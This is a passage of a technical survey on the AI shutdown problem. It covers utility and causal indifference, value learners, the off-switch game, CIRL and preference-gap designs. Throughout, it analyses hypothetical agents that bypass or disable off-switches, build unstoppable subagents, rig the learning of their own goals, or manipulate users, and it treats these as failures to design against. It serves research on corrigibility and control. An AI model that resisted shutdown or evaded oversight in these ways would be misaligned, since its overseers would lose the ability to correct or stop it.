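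The agent still manages the news. Arbital's example is an asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits, so an unpressed button means the asteroid missed. Suppose a miss is worth 100 by $U_N$, a hit is worth 0, and $U_S$ gives 0 in either case. The agent's score rises from 0.75 to 75, as if it had cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%. Once it has made this commitment, a rocket that could deflect the asteroid would add nothing to its score. In the same way, the agent would act as though it could buy a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of winning.

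So fixed weights repair the failure that Soares and colleagues thought was harder to fix, but not the other one. Arbital also calls the method an ad hoc hack. Holding one probability fixed while updating the others could break an agent's reasoning in ways nobody has worked out.

### Causes instead of evidence

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to keep the agent's estimate of whether its shutdown button will be pressed accurate. Arbital introduces their idea through a simpler version that fails, in which the agent looks for a stable action. An action is stable if it is best when the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed, and if taking it leads to that same chance.

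With the asteroid, there may be no such action. Suppose the agent starts from a 10% chance that the button is pressed. Treating this chance as fixed, it plans to press the button exactly when the asteroid hits, which seems to cut the chance of a hit to 10%. But under that plan, the real chance of a press is 99%. If the agent treats 99% as fixed, it does better by pressing exactly when the asteroid misses, which seems to cut the chance of a hit to 1%. The real chance of a press is then 1%, so the agent returns to the first plan, and the cycle repeats forever.

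Olah and Taylor's actual proposal changes what "given no press" means. Instead of asking what an unpressed button would be evidence for, the agent imagines somebody reaching into the world and holding the button up, or pushing it down, without changing anything that happened before. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes this intervention as *do*. The agent then looks for an action $a_0$ that is among the best by this score:

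$$P(\text{no press} \mid a_0)\, E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press});\, a] + P(\text{press} \mid a_0)\, E[U_S \mid do(\text{press});\, a]$$

Holding the button up doesn't affect a coin, so the agent expects 5 from $U_N$ with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. Holding the button up doesn't deflect an asteroid either, so the agent has no reason to build the arm in that case. The agent also chooses correctly in the construction site example, because if the chance of a press is 10%, the obedient software scores 9.1 and the other software scores about −91.

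Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference and judge it an improvement on utility indifference because it gives the agent an incentive to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building incorrigible subagents. Under their definition of the shutdown problem, a system has shut down only if its subagents have shut down too, so an agent that has built a subagent that can't be stopped can't obey a shutdown instruction, even if it willingly switches itself off.

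They add that causal indifference, like utility indifference, gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. A construction agent of this kind would fit every crane with a working off-switch, but would have no incentive to warn people that one was about to topple.

Another doubt raised in the Arbital entry is that real button presses have causes, and the agent discards that information when it imagines an intervention. Suppose that people press the button mainly when they see smoke. An agent that imagines the button going down by itself will picture a shutdown on an ordinary day, and may build machines that halt safely then but not in a fire. More generally, the entry suggests that the agent could end up giving a very low probability to the actual world. When the entry was written, nobody had worked out exactly how such an agent would behave. John Wentworth later proposed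 another design that relies on interventions, in which a single agent is built from component agents with counterfactual beliefs about the button.

### An off-switch that the agent treats as broken

If an indifferent agent acts as though it believes nobody can switch it off, a designer could try to make that belief reasonable. *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to* describes a switch with a tiny chance of being defective. Each time people start the agent, a program draws a random number between 0 and 10^100, and the switch is defective only if the number is 0. The program gives the agent a scrambled version of the number, which a powerful computer needs 0.1 seconds to unscramble, and erases the original.

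If the number is 0, the agent's utility is its normal utility. Otherwise, its utility is a tiny amount, which is larger the less the agent does. Almost everything the agent can hope to achieve therefore depends on the number being 0, so it acts as if the switch is defective and is indifferent to people pressing it. Finding out whether the number is 0 would use computing time that is worth more to the agent than the tiny amount at stake. When somebody presses the switch, a computer inside the switch unscrambles the number, finds that it isn't 0, and terminates the agent.

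Armstrong commented that the scheme fails if the agent can change its normal utility only very slightly, because then it loses little by doing the calculation. A paperclip agent that has filled its tray is in that position. This failure would be safe, since an agent that discovers its switch works has reason to stop acting.

The subagent loophole is more serious. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that is nearly certain its switch works can build a subagent that maximises the normal utility and then terminate itself. The agent collects the tiny reward for stopping, and if the number is 0, the subagent earns the normal utility as well. He called the design "reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable" and thought the same was true of most indifference designs. The post's creator agreed and changed the utility function so that an agent that terminates itself gets no normal utility.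 Armstrong thought this might improve matters, but the agent could still build a subagent and stay on without direct harm to itself. In the same discussion, he suggested that an agent might build a subagent to protect it from interference while it "goes to sleep".

The author later added a note that the post no longer deserves attention, but its loophole is still a clear example of the general problem. The designer had changed the agent's beliefs about its own switch, but the agent's subagent didn't have a switch.

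### The price of a stoppable subagent

The replies to Theorem 6 differ mainly in how much an agent will give up to keep its subagents stoppable. A utility-indifferent agent will give up nothing. Soares and colleagues warn against the other extreme, an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour no matter what it must give up, because it would use valuable resources to keep checking that it could shut down if asked. An agent with the goal of putting ten paperclips in a tray over-verifies for the same reason, since neither agent can be certain that it has met its goal.

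They left open what the price should be. Fixed weights at least make it explicit. If $w$ is the weight on the shutdown branch, the agent gives up as much as

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,\delta$$

in normal utility to avoid a loss of $\delta$ in shutdown utility. On the construction site, where $\delta$ is 1001, a weight of 25% makes the agent willing to pay about 334 units, far more than the whole project is worth. At a weight of 1% it would pay about 10, and at 0.01% about 0.1, barely enough to choose the obedient software. The −1000 is the designer's choice as well. Nothing in $U_N$ or $U_S$ determines how many units of one are worth a unit of the other.

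A bounded goal makes this choice easier. If $U_N$ always stays between 0 and 1, an unstoppable subagent can gain the agent at most 1, so with equal weights a shutdown loss of 2 outweighs every possible gain. The designer can set that figure without knowing what the agent might build. But the loss has to lower $U_S$, which brings back the problem of recognising a subagent. An agent that has finished its paperclips would also keep testing its off-switches, since nothing else would gain it more, so the designer still needs a small penalty on resource use to make it stop.

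Hudson's transformation rewards an agent according to how well it would achieve its original goal if it refused all updates. This basic reward is higher for creating a helper that keeps serving the original goal than for creating one that people might stop, so Hudson adds an extension. He calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals, and he penalises actions that create other kinds of agent. But his definitions assume that the set of penalised actions is known. A designer could list them for a single gridworld robot, but listing them for an agent that can write code and hire contractors requires solving the problem Armstrong failed to solve when he tried to define a subagent.

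*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, for an agent that maximises its discounted total, can meet all five of the 2015 criteria across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off and receive nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it receives more than twice the normal maximum at every step. The proof supports the suspicion of Soares and colleagues that no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ will work, though it doesn't rule out success in a particular environment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* excludes from its scope the preservation of shutdown as a system evolves, along with honesty and the repair of safety measures.

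Several commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* doubt that we can learn much about real machines from results like these, because the results assume exact expected utility maximisers. One said that a mature field would have produced some twenty papers like *Corrigibility*, each weakening the assumptions in a different way. The criticism is fair to Theorem 6 in one respect, since only an ideal maximiser would leave out an off-switch to gain a billionth of a unit of utility, and a system trained on human engineering might include one out of habit. But on a real construction site, leaving out an off-switch could save days of testing, and even an agent that was far from ideal could notice that.

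A comment under Arbital's entry raises a more basic objection, that indifference treats a symptom. The commenter had thought corrigibility should follow from intellectual humility, and that it would come more naturally from either a sound treatment of uncertainty about values or an agent that adopts its users' own preferences about shutdown and self-modification. MIRI's later account partly supports this view, since its researchers now wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". The objection is strong for subagents because people who want to be able to stop a machine also want to be able to stop whatever it builds, so an agent that had adopted their preferences would need no separate rule about its subagents.

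## Indifference and deference in agents that learn their values

A value learner is an agent that adopts its users' preferences, which it infers from evidence such as what people say, how they behave and whether they press a shutdown button. People then no longer need to swap its utility function for another, as long as it keeps learning and builds only subagents that keep learning too.

### A probability for every candidate goal

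Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. According to LessWrong's *value learning*, he argued against simply training an agent on rewards, because maximising specific rewards can diverge from maximising what people value. His agent gives every function in the pool a probability that depends on its history $h$ of actions and observations. It scores an action by averaging over the histories that might follow and over the functions in the pool:

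$$EU(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Suppose an agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that people want ten paperclips and a 0.4 probability that they want ten staples. It scores 1 for making the right thing and 0 for making the wrong thing. If it makes paperclips straight away, its expected score is 0.6. If it can ask people first, asking lowers its score by 0.05, but a reliable answer lets it score 0.95, so it asks.

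The same calculation gives the agent a reason to build subagents that can learn. Suppose it has to leave a factory program running before the answer arrives. A program that makes only paperclips scores 0.6, while one that waits for the answer and follows it scores 0.95. A value learner therefore scores lower if it builds a subagent that can't learn, whereas by Theorem 6 an indifferent agent would not give up anything to prepare its subagents for such a change.

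This reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain. Once it gives paperclips a probability of 0.96, the fixed program scores higher than the one that waits, and the subagent gets only the agent's current best guess. Even a program that waits for an answer about paperclips won't necessarily respond to an order to stop, unless that order is one of the answers it can receive.

### Steering the evidence

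The agent's history includes its own actions, so it may be able to affect which utility function it ends up with. This is the button problem again, except that the agent may influence an answer instead of a button. *Value learners and wireheading* reports Dewey's point that an agent can't deliberately raise the probability of one of the utility functions as long as the probabilities are well-behaved. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a question that might raise the probability of the paperclip utility function above 0.6 might also lower it, and the possible results average 0.6. But the post warns that a system with a starting utility function and some rules for updating it can develop in surprising directions. One of these resembles wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward.

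*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". To make the problem starker, the paper also deducts 1 from the child's reward for asking the mother, whichever career is right.

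| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if banking is the right goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if medicine is the right goal | 0 | 1 |
| Reward by the goal the child adopts | 9 | 1 |

The child would do better to ask the father, whichever goal is right, but it asks the mother because her answer lets it keep the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices change the reward function it ends up with on average. They prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of certain loss under a suitable relabeling of the reward functions.

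A riggable learner also has a use for subagents that don't learn. If a machine can satisfy people who want paperclips more easily than people who want a cure for a disease, it benefits from a program that persuades people to want paperclips instead, and gains nothing by making that program open to correction.

### Compensating the agent for a change of values

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when such steering is a problem for certain agents and presented an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely. His post *Proper value learning through indifference* applied a correction term to changes of value. Suppose the child is working towards banking and expects 10. If the father's answer turns it towards medicine, where it expects 1, it receives a one-off correction of 9. It therefore expects 10 whichever parent it asks and has no reason to avoid the father.

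Compensation has the same drawback here as it does with shutdown. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the agent plans for the long-term success of its old reward function right up to the switch. If it builds a program to run a bank before asking its father, the program inherits only the current goal, because the agent has no reason to let it change careers too.

The corrective reward is one of five methods that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. The other four make the agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate it.

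A *compound reward* uses one reward function if an event happens and another if it doesn't. The event must be unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions can't change its probability. If a sealed coin toss decides whether people want paperclips or staples, the agent can only prepare for both. It therefore has a reason to build helpers that can find out the result. The robot that gave everybody a wristband at a concert also had a compound reward, but its reward depended on who was wearing a wristband, which the robot controlled.

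A *policy counterfactual* replaces such an event with what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. For the concert robot, the default could be to check everybody's identification. This would be a poor policy to follow, since the robot loses 1 for each check, but the robot never has to follow it. The robot gets its reward at the bar for serving people who *would* have a wristband under that policy. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change who those people are, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The drawback is that people can't use the real event to control the agent.

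A *causal counterfactual* restores that control. The designer finds a pair of unriggable events, which the agent can never completely rule out, to stand in for the real event and its opposite. At the concert, the designer counts only drinks served to visitors whom the human inspectors happened to check, adding 1 if the visitor's identification is valid and subtracting 1 if it isn't. The robot usually can't tell whom they have checked, so it has to act as if any visitor might have been. If the real event becomes certain to happen, or certain not to, the agent provably adopts the matching reward function. Before then, both possibilities affect its decisions, so it has some reason to prepare its helpers for either.

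*Effective disbelief* gives the agent a constant reward whenever some unriggable event $Z$ happens, and its usual reward $R$ otherwise:

$$R' = I_Z\, c + (1 - I_Z)\, R$$

Here $I_Z$ is 1 if $Z$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the constant. Nothing the agent does can improve its reward when $Z$ happens, so it acts as though $Z$ were impossible and would bet against it at any odds. If $Z$ is a change in what people want, the agent has no reason to build a helper that could cope with that change.

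Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. Under that assumption, their methods work on reward functions too complicated for people to understand, but the designer still has to find a suitable event or default policy.

### Learning about facts the agent can't change

Armstrong and colleagues later asked when the learning process itself is safe from manipulation. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choices make no difference, on average, to the reward function it learns. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent discovers but can't alter:

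$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Each $\mu$ is a complete description of how the world might work. The agent can learn more about which $\mu$ is true by acting, but its actions can't change which reward function goes with each $\mu$.

If the child knows that its parents agree but not what they will say, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the child can't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which one it asks, so the process is influenceable.

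An agent may still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it must make the other side win. Reversing the goal doesn't change the probability that it will end up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

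An unriggable process guarantees that the agent never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. If designers allow a large enough set of possible worlds, there is also always an uninfluenceable process that leads to the same behaviour. This equivalence is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the example of the parents who may disagree, the matching process needs strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

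Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by making it counterfactual. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own function in the envelope. If it is told instead to maximise the function that the person *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by doing so, because its own message isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

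Armstrong and colleagues compared ordinary and counterfactual learners in a small grid world, training each 1,000 times by trial and error. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1. The counterfactual learner's goal is whatever the mother would say if the learner went straight to her. The scores below treat her answer as correct.

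| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

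In the first case, the ordinary learner knows what its mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it knows that either parent would make it a doctor, so it avoids both. While undecided, it gives half weight to each career, and taking the money seems worth 4.9. An advanced machine with a riggable goal could avoid its programmers for the same reason.

The drawback of an uninfluenceable learning process is that designers have to settle almost everything in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. An agent that learns about a fixed fact has a reason to build subagents to investigate it, but not to sway the answer. But if the fact is what the mother would have said last week,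 neither the agent nor its subagents need to listen when she shouts "stop" today.

### The off-switch game

A rival approach tries to make the agent want people's instructions instead of being indifferent to them. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices: take the action at once, bypassing the off-switch; switch itself off, which gives a utility of 0; or announce the action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

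Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will let it go ahead only if the action is good for her and will otherwise switch it off. A robot never loses by waiting for a rational person, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1). Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, it also has a reason not to switch itself off.

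The result depends on the robot treating a press as information about what the person wants. If lightning disabled the robot 40% of the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would act at once. Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent, by contrast, learns nothing from a press about the value of what it is doing.

People make mistakes, of course. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, and let $p$ be the probability that the action is good. Waiting is then worth

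$$p \times 9 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 10p - 1$$

while acting at once is worth $20p - 10$. At $p = 0.6$, the robot expects 5 from waiting and 2 from acting, so it still waits. The two choices are equal at $p = 0.9$. Above that, the robot's own chance of being wrong is smaller than the person's, and it bypasses the switch.

For a robot with normally distributed beliefs about the action's value, the general result is

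$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\text{slope}] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\Delta$ is what the robot gains by waiting, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of its beliefs, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as the action gets better. The last term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the assumptions behind this formula are usually unrealistic. Its solution allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

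### When the uncertainty runs out

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a value learner loses its reason to defer once it has learned all it can, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot certain that an action is worth +10 expects only +9 if it waits for a person who wrongly stops it one time in ten, so it doesn't wait. *The Off-Switch Game* proves the same point in Corollary 1, where a robot certain of its action's value has a reason to bypass the switch unless the person is perfectly rational.

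Supporters of the approach can reply that a helpful machine ought to behave this way. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off-switch, because if it knows better than the toddler, obeying the toddler helps nobody. The disagreement is therefore about how far people can trust the robot's certainty. A robot that is certain but wrong has a reason to disable its off-switch when people most need it.

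*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that watching a person may not be enough to correct a wrong belief about her goal. Suppose she wants paperclips, so her only sensible move is to pick up wire. The robot initially thinks it four times as likely that either paperclips or staples would satisfy her equally, in which case picking up wire and picking up a strip of staples are equally good moves. When she picks up wire, the probability the robot assigns to her true goal rises from 1/5 to 1/3, so it still thinks the wrong goal is twice as likely. The robot can learn no more than this from her move, even if she never makes a mistake. The paper analyses a pedagogic remedy, in which she chooses her action partly to teach the robot and the robot interprets it accordingly.

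The robot may also have better sources of information than the off-switch, which "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges as an important limitation of its model. In the example with $p = 0.6$ and a person who errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch, learn the action's value for itself at a loss of 0.5, and then decide whether to act, it would expect 5.5. It would therefore disable the switch even though it is still uncertain about the action's value.

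*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the person doesn't see everything the robot sees. For example, a sensor may show that an action is safe this time, even though such actions usually go wrong. If the person can't see the reading, she will sensibly switch the robot off, so the robot expects a payoff of 0 from waiting and 10 from acting.

Designers can't avoid these problems by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations with a range of customers, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

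The game has no move for building a subagent, but the same calculation applies if the robot leaves the decision to one. The robot builds a subagent that defers only if it would defer itself. At $p = 0.6$, a subagent that waits for the person is worth 5 and one that acts at once is worth 2, so the robot builds the one that waits. At $p = 0.95$, they are worth 8.5 and 9, so it builds one with no working off-switch.

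### Errors in the agent's picture of human values

If the true values aren't among the candidates a value learner considers, it can be dangerous even while it is still uncertain. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows this for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns a person's reward function while trying to maximise it. CIRL is the framework behind the off-switch game.

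In his basic example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows the true value and gives advice. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, which makes the machine value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises. This leads to a loss of 50 one time in twenty, or 2.5 on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so on average people are worse off for switching the machine on.

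Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine thinks it knows what the action is worth and ignores the command. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey, the person can advise the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route to the risky action that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the average is negative again. Offering a large reward for shutting down also fails, because even a correctly programmed machine then shuts down instead of doing its job.

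Instead of physically bypassing the switch, a machine could remove the parts of itself that carry out the shutdown. Carey counts such cases as failures to preserve shutdown in subagents.

Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a way to detect such errors. The machine follows orders for a trial period, then checks whether its model predicted them. If not, it defers from then on. Carey's counterexample is a machine that mistakes two different human actions for a single one. It predicts that action perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the worse of the two, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better one.

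These examples are consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes that the machine has correct beliefs about the person's values. But they count against relying on the theorem for an emergency stop, since people are most likely to need one when something in the design has gone wrong. Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL, but he doesn't provide one.

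### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out to define what it would take for people to be in control. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent, together with any subagents, shuts down whenever the person asks, including in situations where she wouldn't in fact have asked.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever she would be better off with it, judging by the information she has.
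- Caution: shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

Without the last condition, an agent could qualify as shutdown-instructable after making itself indispensable, perhaps by taking over a town's water supply. It could be perfectly obedient because nobody would dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the person at least the neutral level of utility on average.

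Value learners usually aim instead for *shutdown alignment*, which means that the agent shuts down whenever it ought to, whether or not anybody asks. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It is still shutdown aligned, because it works out what she values and shuts down when it should. But if she changes her mind and just wants the chatbot to do as it is told, it leaves her with a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

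Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* if, after such a change of mind, it still does at least as well for the person as shutdown would. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the person's vigilance intact. This result is a good argument for wanting obedience as well as alignment, even from an agent that has learned people's values correctly.

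"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" shows that a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the person's values, knows everything the person has observed, has full control over whether it shuts down, and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request. An agent that has built an unstoppable subagent no longer has full control, because shutting down includes shutting down its subagents.

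Causal indifference, in which the agent imagines somebody intervening on the button, requires less than utility indifference. The agent is shutdown instructable if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, some obedient plan exists, and the agent's chosen plan ensures vigilance and caution. Utility indifference also requires that obedience still be possible after the opening move that best serves the normal reward, and that move could be building unstoppable machines. Neither method gives the agent a reason to learn what people value.

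Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that imposes all three conditions as constraints and maximises any reward subject to them. Every agent it produces is shutdown instructable, if such a policy exists. However, the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have little need for the constraints. They suggest approximating vigilance by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. For caution, they suggest impact measures such as attainable utility preservation, though a measure that a subagent can get round would be a weak approximation.

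### Does doubt about values make an agent frugal?

Uncertainty about values doesn't by itself reduce the resources an agent uses. *The Off-Switch Game* points out that if an agent can't learn anything more about its reward function, it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the candidate functions. Whether it limits its resource use therefore depends on which candidates are in that average.

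Take the agent with ten paperclips in its tray, which could gain up to 0.00001 by building a laboratory to check them. Suppose the only site is a meadow. The agent gives probability $q$ to the hypothesis that people would mind losing the meadow, in which case building there costs 0.5. The laboratory is then worth at most

$$0.00001 - 0.5q$$

which is negative if $q$ is greater than 0.00002. A one-in-50,000 chance that people care about the meadow is enough to save it. For an agent with a bounded goal, this is a powerful restraint, and the designer doesn't have to know in advance which places people care about.

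This restraint works only if at least one of the agent's candidate utility functions assigns value to the meadow. Candidates can also cancel out. If the agent thinks people are equally likely to welcome a laboratory there or to regret it, and just as strongly, the expected harm is zero and the agent builds. Further evidence can also remove the restraint by convincing the agent, rightly or wrongly, that nobody cares about the meadow.

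Learning also uses resources. The agent can now doubt both whether it counted the paperclips correctly and whether people wanted them at all. If it is 99.999% sure that people wanted them, it can still gain up to 0.00001 from another interview, a larger survey or a better model of the human brain. An uninfluenceable learner has no reason to bias the survey, but nothing in its design limits the survey's size. A small penalty for each question would stop the agent from asking more, as a penalty for each recount stops the counting, as long as it also covers questions asked by the agent's subagents.

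## Designs that change the structure of the agent's preferences

Utility-indifferent agents and value learners can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks this ability causes much of the trouble with off-switches. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems showing that agents that meet a few innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one condition, so Thornley looks for a solution by considering which conditions an agent could violate.

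### What the theorems prove

In the basic setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. By Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down, by however little, will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it. The theorem has six conditions:

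- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two gambles doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.
- Better Chances: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
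- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good parts of a gamble makes no difference to the agent.

The Second Theorem makes it difficult to design an agent that has no preference about shutdown if the agent also satisfies Completeness, which means that it either prefers one of any two gambles or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer, at least between lives of equal length. If it can find zero to five facts in a short life and zero to five in a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short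 life to the same two in a long one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed.

According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If it expects a shutdown tomorrow, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find the 101 instead. An agent with no patience would not make this trade, but it would be of little use.

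The designs in this field avoid the theorems in different ways.

| Design | How it avoids the theorems |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Gives up Option Set Independence |
| Trained aversion to tampering, or a ranking that puts the off-switch first | Gives up Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation |
| Impatient agents | Give up patience, and some usefulness with it |
| Preferences only between lives of the same length | Give up Completeness |
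| Two component agents | Neither component believes that its actions affect the button |
| Shutdown-seeking agents | Don't avoid them: the agent wants the press |

Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on the most natural idea, which is to train the agent to dislike tampering. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods its trainers tested. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button, enlist other agents to block the real button, or create versions of itself that don't respond to the real button. An aversion that is strong enough in training may also be too weak when the agent later meets an unusually large opportunity.

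*Revisiting the shutdown problem* uses the example of a dog to draw a more hopeful conclusion. Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it than not, so its unconditional preferences don't predict what it does after a request. This is a fair point about whether an agent will obey requests, but it helps less with whether the agent will try to prevent them, because a dog that drops things when asked still has a reason to eat them out of sight.

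### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness and relies on preferential gaps, which people seem to have too. Someone may have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and still have none when the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer accounting.

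Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole life, and its length is the time until somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent prefers nine paperclips to eight in lives of the same length. It has a preferential gap between lives of different lengths, which means it prefers neither, however many extra paperclips one of them contains. A robot with such preferences would still avoid walking off a cliff, because the fall doesn't press the button and the robot would get a life of the same length with fewer paperclips.

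Real choices have uncertain outcomes, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing between gambles. Suppose a paperclip agent will face shutdown after either one day or two. It can make one paperclip on the first day and two on the second, or spend the first day blocking the shutdown button.

| | Chance of shutdown after day 1 | Paperclips with shutdown after day 1 | Paperclips with shutdown after day 2 | Ordinary expected total |
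|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block it | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the shutdown button only because doing so makes a longer life more likely, even though leaving the button alone would give it one more paperclip whichever day the shutdown came. In an earlier version of the proposal, Thornley required only that the agent choose an option that is at least as good as the alternative for every length of life and better for some. He calls this principle Timestep Dominance.

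Timestep Dominance is silent when one option is better for short lives and another for long ones. Thornley's later rule, Neutrality+, covers those cases too. He proves that POST and some further conditions imply it. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. One way to picture this is to give every length $\ell$ a fixed weight $w_\ell$ that no action can change:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\, E[U \mid \text{length } \ell;\, a]$$

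With equal weights, leaving the button alone scores 2 and blocking it scores 1. The agent therefore won't give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown.

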